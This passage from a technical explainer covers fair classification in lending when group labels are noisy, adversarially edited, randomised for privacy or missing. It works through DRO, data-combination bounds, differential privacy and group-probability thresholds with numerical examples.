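The bound uses total variation distance, which measures how different two populations are. Let $P_a$ be the distribution of people in true group a, and $\hat P_a$ the distribution in recorded group a. For any set S of people, compare the share of each population that belongs to S. The distance is the largest difference that any set can produce:

$$TV(P_a,\hat P_a)=\max_S\,\big|P_a(S)-\hat P_a(S)\big|$$

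The approved applicants are one such set, so a group's true approval rate differs from its recorded rate by at most this distance. If training makes every recorded group's approval rate equal to the overall rate, each true group's rate is within this distance of the overall rate.

A lender can't calculate the distance without the true groups. But if a group has the same size in the records as in reality, the distance is at most the group's flip rate. A 20% flip rate therefore permits a violation of up to 20 points, and the worst case can occur:

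| | Truly group 1 | Truly group 0 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as group 1 | 800, of whom 500 approved | 200, none approved | 50% |
| Recorded as group 0 | 200, all approved | 800, of whom 300 approved | 50% |

Approval rates are equal across the recorded groups, but the true groups' rates are 70% and 30%, each 20 points from the overall rate and 40 points apart. With random errors and a blind classifier, the true rates would have been equal too.

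The condition on group sizes matters. If group 1 has 1,800 people, group 0 has 200, and the flip rate is 20%, then 69% of the people recorded as group 0 belong to group 1, and group 0's true approval rate could differ from its recorded rate by 69 percentage points. Equal opportunity is also more vulnerable to these errors than demographic parity, because they can be concentrated among people who would repay. If half of each group would repay and every wrong record belongs to a repayer, an overall flip rate of 20% becomes 40% among repayers.

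Randomly flipped group labels can also cancel the effect of fairness training that does not correct for them. *FairSplit* (2026) tested a fairness penalty for image classifiers on photographs of celebrities. With 10% of the group labels flipped, the demographic parity gap was 28 points. With 30% flipped, it was 53 points, the same as with no penalty.

### Distributionally robust constraints

Wang, Guo and colleagues' simpler remedy is distributionally robust optimization (DRO). The true group must be one of the populations within distance γ of the recorded group, where γ is the flip rate, so the lender requires the constraint to hold for all of them. Training begins with equal weight on every record in a recorded group and repeats three steps:

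1. The learner adjusts the classifier slightly to reduce its errors plus the priced violations.
2. The algorithm raises the price of each violated constraint.
3. An imaginary adversary moves weight towards the records that make the violation worse. It may move at most a share γ of the group's weight, and may move it onto records from other groups.

For demographic parity, the adversary's best move is to shift weight from refused applicants to approved ones, or the reverse. This changes the group's approval rate by γ, unless the rate reaches 0 or 100% first. The robust constraint therefore amounts to subtracting the flip rate from c, the cap on each group's distance from the overall rate. If the cap is 25 points and the flip rate is 20%, each recorded group's rate must be within 5 points of the overall rate. With equal-sized groups, the correction for random errors would multiply the cap by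 0.6 and allow 15 points.

If the cap is below 20 points, the only rules that satisfy the robust constraint are to approve everyone or nobody.

### What an auxiliary data set can settle

The other remedy, soft group assignments, uses more detailed information. It comes from an auditing method that Kallus, Mao and Zhou developed in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*. Their auditor has two data sets and can't match individuals between them. One contains decisions, outcomes and proxies, and the other contains proxies and true groups.

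The recorded group can serve as the proxy. The lender whose true approval rates of 60% and 40% appear as 56% and 44% approved 560 of the 1,000 people recorded as group 1. According to the auxiliary data, 200 of those 1,000 truly belong to group 0, but the data don't identify them, so anywhere from none to all of the 200 may have been approved. The same is true of the 200 members of group 1 recorded as group 0. Group 1 could therefore have received anywhere from 360 to 760 of the 1,000 approvals, with the rest going to group 0, so the true disparity could be anywhere from −28 to +52 percentage points.

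In general, if n people share a proxy value, the lender approved v of them and m of them belong to the group, then

$$\max(0,\,v+m-n)\;\le\;\text{approved members of the group}\;\le\;\min(v,\,m)$$

Kallus and colleagues proved that, for two groups, the interval built from these limits contains exactly the disparities that fit both data sets. More records of the same kind can't shrink the interval. For approval rates, it narrows to a single value only if the proxies perfectly predict either the group or the decision, or if the auditor adds an assumption, such as that decisions are unrelated to group among people with the same proxies. Kallus and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic for coarse proxies such as surname and location.

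In a test on 14,903 US mortgage applications with self-reported race, the method used county, income or both as proxies for race. Every interval contained the true disparity, but the intervals were wide and all included zero. In a study of dosing for the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race much better and the intervals were narrow.

Wang, Guo and colleagues turned this audit into a training constraint. The constraint gives each combination of decision, outcome and recorded group a weight equal to the share of people in it who truly belong to group a. The weights are unknown, but within each recorded group they must average to the share found in the auxiliary data. In each round, a linear program finds the allowed weights that maximize the total penalty for violations. The learner then takes a small step to reduce its errors and that penalty, and the algorithm updates how heavily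 each violation is penalized.

The auxiliary data need only the recorded and true groups, not features or outcomes. Training is difficult because each change to the classifier changes who gets approved, and therefore which weights are allowed. One version of the algorithm provably approaches the best classifier that satisfies the robust constraint, but it must solve a hard non-convex problem in every round and returns a randomised mixture of classifiers. The experiments used the simpler version described above, which has no such proof.

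### What robustness cost in two case studies

The first case study used the Adult dataset, with 48,842 people in three racial groups, and required each group's true positive rate to be no more than 5 percentage points below the overall rate. The second used data on 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, grouped by education, and capped the gap from the overall rate at 3 points for both true and false positive rates. Wang, Guo and colleagues changed recorded groups at random and used the recorded group as a feature.

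Each cell below gives the error, then the largest unfavourable gap, in points, between a true group's rate and the overall rate. The gaps are the published violations plus the permitted 5 or 3 points.

| | Adult, DRO | Adult, soft assignments | Credit, DRO | Credit, soft assignments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% flipped | 15.2% / 5.2 | 14.8% / 0.2 | 20.6% / 2.4 | 18.2% / 3.0 |
| 20% flipped | 20.0% / 0.5 | 15.7% / 0.2 | 20.9% / 2.2 | 18.2% / 3.4 |
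| 30% flipped | 21.6% / 0.6 | 15.8% / 5.2 | 21.2% / 2.4 | 19.8% / 0.5 |
| 40% flipped | 20.9% / 3.1 | 18.8% / 3.4 | 21.0% / 1.3 | 21.3% / 0.2 |
| 50% flipped | 21.9% / 2.0 | 21.8% / 5.4 | 21.1% / 1.5 | 21.1% / 1.6 |

Without constraints, the error was 14.5% on Adult and 18.0% on the credit data, with gaps of 7.3 and 5.6 points. Constraints on the true groups closed most of the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. Ordinary constraints on the recorded groups also kept the error low, but violations on the true groups grew with the flip rate.

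The robust methods controlled the true gaps. Four of the 20 averages exceed the cap, but by at most 0.4 points, which is within one standard error. But DRO became much less accurate. Predicting a low income for everyone in Adult gives an error of about 24%, and at 20% flips DRO lost more than half of the ordinary classifier's advantage over that rule. Soft assignments lost only 1.2 points at 20% flips, but at 50% flips they did no better than DRO.

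Because the flips were random, the experiment measures how much accuracy is lost by protecting against patterned errors, but it doesn't test whether the protection works. The reported classification error of 20% is also lower than exact worst-case protection should allow. Only about 24% of the people in Adult are high earners, so an adversary that can move a fifth of a group's weight can replace nearly all the high earners the classifier finds with ones it misses. The group's worst-case true positive rate is then close to zero, and the exact DRO constraint permits only classifiers that find about 5% of high earners or fewer. Such classifiers are wrong for almost 23% of people. The training software used convex approximations of the constraints, extra slack and a gradual search for the worst weights, so it probably enforced a weaker constraint than the one stated.

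### An adversary who edits the training sample

Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021), in *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, make no assumption about which records are wrong. In their model, an adversary sees the whole training sample, knows the learning algorithm and can choose any fraction η of the people and change their recorded group. Since η is a fraction of the whole sample, an adversary with η = 5% can relabel every member of a group that makes up 5% of the sample.

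The theory therefore needs the same kind of condition as the denoised constraints. For approval rates, the members of each group whom the best fair classifier approves must make up at least a share λ of the population. The lender then minimizes error on the edited records under two constraints. Apart from a small allowance for sampling error, they are:

- In each recorded group, the approved people must make up at least λ − η of the sample.
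- The lowest recorded approval rate divided by the highest must be at least $\tau\left(\frac{1-\eta/\lambda}{1+\eta/\lambda}\right)^2$, where τ here is the target for the true ratio.

The minimum number of approvals excludes classifiers whose ratio the adversary could change a lot by editing a few records. The lower target for the ratio keeps the best fair classifier eligible even after the adversary has lowered its recorded ratio. With τ = 0.8, λ = 0.25 and η = 1%, the recorded ratio must be at least 0.68. DRO makes the constraint stricter, whereas this method relaxes it and accepts a limited violation.

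Celis and colleagues prove that, with enough records and η below λ/2, the classifier's error is at most about 2η above that of the best fair classifier. Its true ratio is at least about

$$\tau-\frac{8\eta\tau}{\lambda-2\eta}$$

With the same τ and λ, this is 0.77 if the adversary edits 0.1% of the records and 0.52 if it edits 1%. Once η reaches λ/10, which is 2.5% here, the formula gives no guarantee. The 2η loss of accuracy arises because edits can change the measured error of an attribute-aware classifier, so it should disappear for blind classifiers, whose measured error the edits can't affect.

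The condition on λ is necessary. Without it, however small η is, no algorithm can guarantee both an error less than 50 percentage points above the best fair classifier's and a ratio within 0.3 of a target of 0.8. The proof constructs populations that the adversary can make indistinguishable, each with a good classifier but with none that is good for all of them. Even with the condition, any algorithm that makes the fairness loss much smaller than η/λ must lose a lot of accuracy in some cases. Both results apply to reasonably flexible families of classifiers that can use the group.

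The main experiment used COMPAS, with sex as the protected attribute and a target ratio of 0.9. The adversary edited 3.5% of the training records, choosing people in one group who received an unfavourable prediction from the best fair classifier. One version targeted people whose predictions were correct, and the other targeted people whose predictions were wrong. Each cell gives the ratio and accuracy on unedited test records.

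| Method | Correct predictions edited | Wrong predictions edited |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.80 / 67% | 0.80 / 67% |
| Celis and colleagues' method | 0.92 / 60% | 0.91 / 61% |
| Threshold shifting | 0.87 / 65% | 0.83 / 58% |
| Scaled tolerance | at most 0.84 / about 65% | 0.97 / 57% |

Their method was the only one of these to reach the target against both adversaries, but it lost 6 or 7 points of accuracy. Threshold shifting aimed for equalized odds, so its ratio isn't a fair test of it. The theorem guarantees nothing here, because women make up only about a fifth of COMPAS and λ can't exceed the smallest group's share.

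On synthetic data, editing 5% of the records cut the accuracy of the denoised constraint from 100% to 80%, while the new method stayed at 99.9%. But the unconstrained classifier already met the test's target ratio of 0.8, so the result shows only that the new method avoided an unnecessary correction.

### What the lender gives up

In the example with recorded approval rates of 56% and 44%, assuming random errors would narrow the possible disparities to a single value. A classifier that is safe for the whole range must satisfy constraints that are mostly irrelevant to the actual population, which reduces its accuracy. Celis and colleagues give an example in which DRO's accuracy falls close to 50%. Their own method loses less accuracy, but its guarantee is useful only when very few records are wrong.

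Worst-case training therefore seems best suited to a lender with a few suspicious records. If a fifth of the records are wrong, checking the true groups of a sample of approved and refused applicants would probably help more, because the lender would learn how the errors relate to the decisions.

### The worst case for threshold shifting

The closest equivalent for threshold shifting is Bharti and colleagues' worst-case method for lenders that have only a predicted group. Their bound on the disparity is simple when equal numbers of people are wrongly placed in each group. Let u be the share of all applicants wrongly placed in group 1, and also the share wrongly placed in group 0. Let $q_1$ and $q_0$ be the shares of all applicants who are recorded in each group and would repay. Then

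$$\text{true positive disparity}\;\le\;\text{recorded disparity}+u\left(\frac1{q_1}+\frac1{q_0}\right)$$

If the groups are the same size, half of each group would repay, and 4% of all records are wrong, the last term is 16 points. Changing the probabilities can't reduce it, because it depends only on the group predictor and the outcomes. The bound also requires that the recorded rates not be too close to 0 or 100%, which the lender can check without knowing the true groups. In this example, the rates must be between 8% and 92%, but if 20% of the records were wrong, they would have to be between 40% and 60%.

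When all the errors record members of one group as members of the other, the rule with the smallest worst-case disparity approves the two recorded groups at different rates. Suppose each recorded group has 500 repayers, but 80 of those recorded as group 0 truly belong to group 1. If the lender approves 400 repayers in each recorded group and the 80 are all among those it refuses, it approves 400 of the 420 true members of group 0 and 400 of the 580 true members of group 1, a disparity of 26 percentage points. Approving 457 repayers in recorded group 1 instead lowers the worst case to 16 points in either direction.

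This method minimizes the worst case instead of enforcing a fixed cap, so it can't be left with no permissible rule, as DRO can. It covers two groups and yes-or-no predictions. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) gives a related bound for scores, on the gap between average score and average outcome in a true group, weighted by the group's size. That gap is at most the same weighted gap in the predicted group plus the share of people whose membership the proxy gets wrong. The added term can be smaller if the score is very accurate.

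Neither bound covers an employer that fits its thresholds on maliciously edited records and then applies them using each applicant's true group, and there appears to be no worst-case guarantee that does. Awasthi and colleagues' guarantee for this setup depends on conditions that an adversary could easily break, and Celis and colleagues tested threshold shifting only as a comparison method.

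## Deliberately randomised records, used in training and in decisions

A lender doesn't have to guess or bound the error rate if the errors were added deliberately. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response in 1965 as a way to get honest answers to awkward survey questions. In a lending version, software on the applicant's side reports the true group with probability 80% and the other group with probability 20%. The lender sees only the report, so any applicant can plausibly deny what it shows.

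Local differential privacy measures the strength of this protection. A mechanism has privacy level ε if, for every recorded value z and every pair of true groups a and a′,

$$P(\hat A=z\mid A=a)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\hat A=z\mid A=a')$$

Here the largest ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so ε = ln 4, or about 1.39. Seeing the record can multiply the odds that someone belongs to a given group by at most four. If a tenth of applicants belong to group 0, the odds that any one of them does are 1 to 9. A record of group 0 raises those odds to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. A smaller ε means more flips, and at ε = 0 the record carries no information about the person's group.

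With k groups, the mechanism reports the true group with probability $e^\varepsilon/(k-1+e^\varepsilon)$ and otherwise picks one of the other groups at random. With six groups and ε = ln 4, only 44% of records are correct. Asking the same person again weakens the protection, because two freshly randomised reports that agree multiply the odds of the reported group against any other by 16. The lender should therefore ask once and reuse the answer.

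LinkedIn uses randomised response to measure fairness but not to make decisions, as Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) describe in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*. About 6% of its US members have reported their race or ethnicity, in six categories. LinkedIn randomises these answers at ε = 4.5, which changes 5.26% of them, combines them with estimates from surnames and locations, and deletes the individual data after each measurement. At this ε, a randomised answer can still shift the odds on a member's true group by a factor of 90, so most of the protection comes from encryption and deletion. A lender that trains on randomised groups has to store deliberately falsified race records. LinkedIn's team rejected a design that did this because it could leave members with lasting and possibly wrong labels.

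### Rules that ignore the record

For blind rules, Mozannar and colleagues prove that exact fairness on recorded groups and on true groups are equivalent with an argument about averages. Let $w_{ji}$ be the share of people recorded in group j who truly belong to group i. Then the recorded approval rates are

$$\hat r_j=\sum_i w_{ji}\,r_i$$

The shares in each row add up to one, so if every true rate is 50%, every recorded rate is 50% too. Unless the records are pure noise, the matrix of shares has an inverse, so only one set of true rates can produce a given set of recorded rates. If every recorded rate is 50%, every true rate must therefore be 50%.

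The argument works for any number of groups. It covers equalized odds when applied separately to repayers and defaulters, and it also covers equal accuracy and equal default rates among approved applicants. A lender that tolerates some disparity still has to tighten the tolerance, as Lamy and colleagues do.

The formula assumes that, within each true group, the lender approves people with wrong records as often as people with right ones. With randomised records, a blind rule always meets this condition, but a rule that uses the record usually doesn't.

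### Rules that use the record

Suppose a lender has found two cut-offs that give both groups a true positive rate of 70%. Group 1 has the higher cut-off. Under group 0's cut-off, 85% of group 1's repayers would get a loan, and under group 1's cut-off only 50% of group 0's repayers would. If the lender chooses each applicant's cut-off from the randomised record, a fifth of each group gets the wrong one:

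$$\text{group 1: } 0.8\times70\%+0.2\times85\%=73\%$$
$$\text{group 0: } 0.8\times70\%+0.2\times50\%=66\%$$

An audit based on the same records would show the gap in the wrong direction. If each group has the same number of repayers, 80% of those recorded as group 1 are members of group 1, whose rate under that cut-off is 70%, and 20% are members of group 0, whose rate is 50%. Their average rate is 66%, compared with 73% for recorded group 0. A lender that responded by lowering the cut-off for recorded group 1 would usually widen the true gap.

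Mozannar and colleagues prove the general point by constructing two rules. One satisfies equalized odds between the true groups but generally not between the recorded groups, and the other does the reverse. Ordinary threshold shifting on randomised records therefore can't guarantee any particular level of fairness.

### Training first, then corrected thresholds

Their repair adapts the two-step procedure of Woodworth and colleagues. The lender splits its records in half and does the following:

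1. On the first half, it trains an attribute-blind classifier with the reductions approach, using the recorded groups in the constraint and a tolerance that shrinks as the number of records grows.
2. On the second half, it estimates the classifier's true positive and false positive rates in the true groups, then chooses approval probabilities that allow for wrong records at decision time.

Because the first classifier is blind, the lender can recover its true rates from the recorded ones much as Celis and colleagues do. The new part is the allowance for decisions. Let $p_{r,a}$ be the probability of approving someone recorded in group a to whom the classifier gave answer r. With two groups, a 20% flip rate and a′ for the other group, someone who truly belongs to group a faces the probability

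$$\tilde p_{r,a}=0.8\,p_{r,a}+0.2\,p_{r,a'}$$

The lender imposes equalized odds on the $\tilde p$ values, and the problem remains a linear program.

In the earlier vendor example, the vendor's own answers had an error of 17.5% and disparities of 20 and 10 points. The table shows the results of each way of correcting them at a flip rate of 20%. Disparities are between true groups, in percentage points.

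| Probabilities fitted on | Applied using | True positive disparity | False positive disparity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | True groups | 0 | 0 | 22.0% |
| Recorded groups | True groups | 7.3 | 3.7 | 20.4% |
| Recorded groups | Recorded groups | 11.7 | 5.9 | 20.3% |
| True groups | Recorded groups | 6.9 | 3.5 | 21.9% |
| Recorded groups, corrected | Recorded groups | 0 | 0 | 24.3% |

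In the third row, the recorded groups' rates are equal, so an audit based on the records would find nothing wrong. Flips reduce the difference in treatment, so the correction has to make it larger to compensate. The lender approves 80% of group 1's yeses and 7% of group 0's noes with correct records, compared with 69% and 10% with randomised ones. At a flip rate of 40%, the same calculation gives an error of 31.7%.

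Although the corrected rule equalises the group rates, the randomisation that protects applicants' privacy also helps determine who within each group gets a loan. A repayer from group 0 has a 73% chance of approval if the record is right and 49% if it is wrong. In group 1, the chances are 62% and 91%.

### The guarantee and its price

If the lender has enough records, then with probability at least 1 − δ the two-step rule's disparity between true groups is at most

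$$\frac{8kC^2}{q^2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(64/\delta)}{2n}},\qquad C=\frac{k-2+e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

Here n is the number of records, k the number of groups, and q the share of records in the rarest combination of group and outcome. C is the privacy penalty. For two groups, it is 1 if the records are correct, 4/3 at a flip rate of 20%, and 3 at 40%. To keep the bound constant, the lender needs $C^4$ times as many records as without randomisation, which is about 3 times as many at a 20% flip rate and 81 times as many at 40%.

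The absolute numbers overestimate the records needed by too much to be useful for planning. With two groups, four equally common combinations and 20% flips, guaranteeing a disparity below 5 percentage points with 95% confidence would take about 300 million records.

The second step keeps the model's complexity out of this formula. After the first step alone, the bound on disparity contains the complexity multiplied by C, while the bound on error doesn't depend on privacy. The second step moves that product into the bound on error.

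That part of the proof seems to set the error bound slightly too low. It uses Woodworth and colleagues' result that removing a disparity of α adds at most α to the error, but that result assumes the groups are correct at decision time. In the vendor example, as the flip rate approaches 50%, enforcing exact equalized odds pushes the error towards 50%. This is 32.5 points above the vendor's own error, although the vendor's largest disparity was only 20 points. The bound probably needs a larger constant when ε is small.

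Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on the Adult dataset, using logistic regression with sex as the protected attribute. Over ten random splits, the two-step rule had a lower disparity than the first step alone at every privacy level. It was also less accurate, but the gap narrowed as privacy weakened. Part of that gap may come from splitting the data, since the first-step rule was trained on all the training records. In independent tests, Ghosh and colleagues found that the two-step method was one of four fair classifiers that consistently did well.

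The first step can also handle people who decline to state their group. The learner trains on everyone, while the auditor measures disparity only among those who answered. For a blind rule and equalized odds, this still works if the chance of answering depends on group and outcome, but not if it also depends on the other features. The second step can't be used if nobody states their group at decision time.

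### A different randomiser

Unequal flip rates can also achieve a given ε. In *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025) propose recording members of the larger group by a fair coin toss and members of the smaller group correctly with probability $1-e^{-\varepsilon}/2$. At ε = ln 4, a record is correct with probability 50% in the larger group and 87.5% in the smaller. They replaced randomised response with this mechanism in both steps of the method. On law-school data, it gave similar accuracy and a smaller equalized-odds disparity at most privacy levels. On Adult, it reduced the disparity when privacy was weak, but when privacy was strong it was more accurate and less fair.

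The reasoning behind the mechanism is weaker than these results. They chose the flip rates to minimise the gap in outcomes between recorded groups, which they call data unfairness. With groups of equal size, a true 20-point gap in repayment rates would appear as 12 points under randomised response and 8.7 under their mechanism, although actual repayment would be unchanged. Their theorem linking this measure to fairer classifiers also requires strong assumptions, including that the compared classifiers are equally accurate.

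### A trusted party with correct records

Randomised response protects applicants from the lender. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) instead lets a trusted party, such as a regulator, hold the correct groups, and limits what the finished model reveals. Under this central form of differential privacy, changing one person's group can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, plus a small allowance in some versions.

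A trained model can reveal people's groups even if they were encrypted during training. A support vector machine, for example, stores some of its training records, so if race is a feature, anyone with the model can read those people's race. Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about any one training record, but it doesn't hide patterns in the population. If postcodes reveal race perfectly, the lender can still infer a person's race from their postcode.

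Their private version of threshold shifting starts from a model trained without groups. The regulator counts the people with each combination of answer, group and outcome, adds random noise to the counts, and solves the usual linear program with a slightly looser tolerance. At ε = ln 4, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about two people, whatever the size of the data set. Under randomised response at the same ε, a lender estimating how many of 2,500 approved repayers belong to group 1 would have a standard error of about 33 people. The counts can therefore be much more accurate at the same ε if someone is trusted with the true records.

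For 10,000 records, two groups and four equally common combinations of group and outcome, the bounds allow up to 1.8 points more error and 1.2 points more disparity than ordinary threshold shifting, with 95% confidence. They cover only the training records. The lender still needs each new applicant's true group, and Jagielski and colleagues point out that a regulator who can help train a model once probably can't take part in every decision.

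Their private version of constrained training avoids that problem. In each round of the reductions approach, the auditor adds noise to the measured violations, and the learner picks a classifier at random, with better ones more likely to be chosen. Each round uses up some of the privacy allowance, so running more rounds requires more noise in each. A larger B, the cap on the auditor's penalties, still improves fairness but now also increases the error.

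The table summarises the bounds for both kinds of privacy, leaving out constants and the effects of group size. For central privacy, it shows only the part of the bound that privacy adds.

| Method | Group needed at decision time | Extra error | Extra disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised records, constrained training only | None | No effect of privacy | $C/\sqrt n$, plus $C/B$ |
| Randomised records, both steps | Randomised group | $C/\sqrt n$, plus $C/B$ | $C^2/\sqrt n$ |
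| Trusted party, threshold shifting | True group | $1/(n\varepsilon)$ | $1/(n\varepsilon)$ |
| Trusted party, constrained training | None | $B/\sqrt{n\varepsilon}$ | $1/B$, plus $1/\sqrt{n\varepsilon}$ |

Ten times as many records would cut the extra error from private threshold shifting to a tenth, but would cut the noise terms for private constrained training only to about a third. The comparison slightly favours threshold shifting, because its extra error is measured against ordinary threshold shifting, while constrained training is measured against the best fair classifier in the family.

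### Why blind rules pay more for privacy

Jagielski and colleagues also show that forbidding the use of the group can increase the accuracy lost to privacy. Suppose a lender may either approve nobody or approve everyone with a certain feature, and the groups' false positive rates must be within 1 point of each other. Each group has 1,000 defaulters, and the feature rule approves 100 of them in one group and 90 in the other, a gap of exactly 1 point. If one approved defaulter moves from the second group to the first, the gap rises to about 1.2 points. A lender that cannot use the group can then apply the feature rule only about 85% of the time.

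One person's group has substantially changed the best available decision rule, so hiding that person's group takes a lot of noise. An attribute-aware lender could instead approve a few more people in the second group. In the paper's theorem, the best achievable error can be more sensitive to a single record for blind rules than for attribute-aware ones, by a factor on the order of one over the tolerance. For a tolerance of 1 point, that factor is on the order of 100.

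Their experiment used about 2,000 records, each describing a US community, to predict high rates of violent crime. Private threshold shifting gave good combinations of accuracy and fairness at meaningful privacy levels, but private constrained training did not. They calculate that constrained training would reach the same trade-off with meaningful privacy on ten copies of the data, or about 20,000 records. A small lender that can't use the group in decisions may therefore lose too much accuracy if it combines fairness with this kind of privacy.

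More recent work has concentrated on thresholds. *Fairness Meets Privacy* (2025), for example, adds a private correction for demographic parity to classifiers with more than two possible decisions. Xue and Yu (2026), in *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy*, treat data spread over several servers, such as those of different hospitals, and protect the whole record instead of just the group. Under demographic parity, the best cut-offs for two groups are

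$$\tfrac12+\frac{s}{2\pi_1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tfrac12-\frac{s}{2\pi_0}$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are the groups' shares of the population, so once the scores and shares are known, only the number s remains to be found. Testing many values of s separately would use up the privacy allowance. Xue and Yu store the counts in a binary tree, where each person affects only one count per level, so about a thousand candidate values need around ten levels. Their rule still uses each new person's true group, both to calculate the score and to choose the cut-off.

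## Deciding without the group: thresholds that follow estimated group probabilities

The best cut-offs for demographic parity depend on each applicant's true group, but many lenders don't know that group when they decide. A lender with a sample of past applicants whose true groups are known can use it to estimate the probability that a new applicant with features x belongs to each group. The best cut-off for that applicant is then an average of two group cut-offs, weighted by these probabilities.

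### Deriving the rule

The lender's decision is correct with probability P(Y=1|x) if it approves an applicant and 1 − P(Y=1|x) if it refuses. Approving rather than refusing therefore changes the expected number of correct decisions by 2P(Y=1|x) − 1.

Approval also changes the disparity. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the groups' shares of all applicants, and f(x) the probability that the lender approves someone with features x. By Bayes' rule, group 1's approval rate is the average of $f(x)\,P(A=1\mid x)/p_1$ over all applicants, and group 0's rate has the same form. The disparity is therefore the average of f(x)D(x), where

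$$D(x)=\frac{P(A=1\mid x)}{p_1}-\frac{P(A=0\mid x)}{p_0}$$

If group 1 has the higher approval rate, put a price λ on the disparity, as in constrained training. The lender should approve an applicant when the gain in accuracy exceeds the priced disparity, 2P(Y=1|x) − 1 > λD(x). Rearranging gives

$$P(Y=1\mid x)>\frac12+\frac{\lambda}{2}\left[\frac{P(A=1\mid x)}{p_1}-\frac{P(A=0\mid x)}{p_0}\right]$$

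In *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, Menon and Williamson (2018) proved that the optimal classifier has this form, with a threshold that varies from person to person. With groups of equal size and λ = 0.1, the thresholds are as follows.

| Probability of belonging to group 1 | Cut-off |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 0% | 0.40 |

When the groups differ in size, the ordinary cut-off of 0.5 applies to people whose group probabilities match the population shares. If group 1 makes up 90% of applicants, someone equally likely to belong to either group is five times as likely as the average applicant to belong to group 0. At λ = 0.02, that person's cut-off is 0.46.

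If the features reveal nothing about the group, D(x) is zero for everyone and the cut-off is always 0.5. No correction is needed because a blind rule can't create a disparity in that case.

Equal opportunity uses the same calculation among repayers only, so D(x) compares the joint probabilities of repaying and belonging to each group. Equalized odds needs two multipliers, one for each outcome.

### The price depends on what the lender knows

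In this example, a lender scores applicants from two groups of equal size, and each score is the applicant's true chance of repaying. Group 1's scores are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1, and group 0's from 0 to 0.8. A single cut-off of 0.5 approves 62.5% of group 1 and 37.5% of group 0, a disparity of 25 percentage points. The lender also knows whether each applicant lives in the north or the south of the city. The north contains 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, and within each group the district is unrelated to score or repayment.

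If the lender knew the true groups, a penalty of 0.1 on disparity would give cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.4 and approve half of each group. When it doesn't know them, it has to estimate each applicant's group. Scores between 0.2 and 0.8 are equally common in both groups, so in that range only the district helps with the estimate. The same penalty then gives cut-offs of 0.56 in the north and 0.44 in the south, which leaves a disparity of 16 points. To reach parity, the lender must raise the penalty to about 0.28, which moves the cut-offs to 0.67 and 0.33. A penalty fitted where the lender knows the groups is therefore too low where it doesn't, and the lender has to refit it whenever the available information changes.

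Parity also reduces accuracy more when less is known about group membership. The error is 28.8% with a single cut-off, 30.0% at parity when groups are known, and 32.2% at parity when only districts are known.

The blind rule also hurts some members of the group it is meant to help. Under the single cut-off, the lender approves 37.5% of group 0 wherever they live. At parity, it approves 58% of group 0 in the south but only 17% in the north, where it treats them as probable members of group 1.

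### Why guessing the group fails

Assigning each applicant to the more probable group and then using ordinary group cut-offs generally fails to achieve fairness, according to *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*. In the paper's illustration, this shortcut left the uncorrected model's gap in place. The paper concerns regression, the prediction of numbers such as loan amounts, but the shortcut fails for yes-or-no decisions too. Here is the two-district example with everyone in the north assigned to group 1.

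| How the lender sets the cut-offs | North | South | True disparity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25 points | 28.8% |
| Best cut-offs for the true groups, applied to guessed groups | 0.60 | 0.40 | 10 points | 30.0% |
| Equal approval rates between guessed groups | 0.56 | 0.44 | 16 points | 29.2% |
| Equal approval rates between true groups | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 32.2% |

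The guesses here act like a record with random errors. In the second row, some people get the wrong cut-off, and in the third row, the lender underestimates the disparity and corrects too little.

The lender can fix the problem in this example by refitting the two cut-offs against true groups in its sample, which gives the last row. The result is also the optimal blind rule, but only because district gives just two levels of certainty about a person's group. With richer features, guessing each person's group treats someone with a 51% chance of belonging to group 1 the same as someone with a 99% chance. Moving the cut-off for the first person loses as much accuracy as moving it for the second, but barely reduces the disparity.

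The regression paper uses the same quantity D(x). Its penalty for changing a prediction is the squared change divided by the size of D(x), so the optimal correction mainly changes predictions for people whose group is fairly certain. It matches people who probably belong to different groups and moves their predictions towards each other. With equal groups, known membership and a weight of 1 on unfairness, a matched pair with predictions of 70 and 50 moves to 62 and 58. If each person's group is only 80% certain, they move to about 63 and 57.

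This compromise comes from penalising the squared distance between the groups' predictions. If the lender instead penalises the share of people whose predictions differ, the solution makes some pairs equal and leaves the others unchanged.

### A noisy record as one more feature

If the lender has an unreliable group record for each applicant, *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* recommends treating it as another feature and estimating the probability of the true group from all the features together. The blind rule stays the same if the record is pure noise and becomes a set of ordinary group cut-offs if the record is perfect.

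Suppose the lender in the example also has a group record with a 20% flip rate, and its errors are unrelated to the district. When the record and the district agree, the odds that the applicant belongs to the group they indicate are 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. When they disagree, the odds are even. The lender can reach parity with cut-offs of 0.67 and 0.33 where the two agree and 0.5 everywhere else. The error is 31.1%, about halfway between the errors with districts alone and with true groups.

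### Plugging estimates into the formula

The true probabilities are unknown, so practical methods estimate them. In *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) estimate the probabilities with ordinary models, then search for the single penalty on disparity that meets the tolerance. Their main version uses the group at decision time, but they also derive the optimal rule for decisions made without it. They report that their methods compare favourably with existing ones on benchmark data.

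They also proved that each further reduction in disparity lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. In the two-district example, halving the disparity lowers accuracy by 0.9 points, and removing the other half lowers it by another 2.6.

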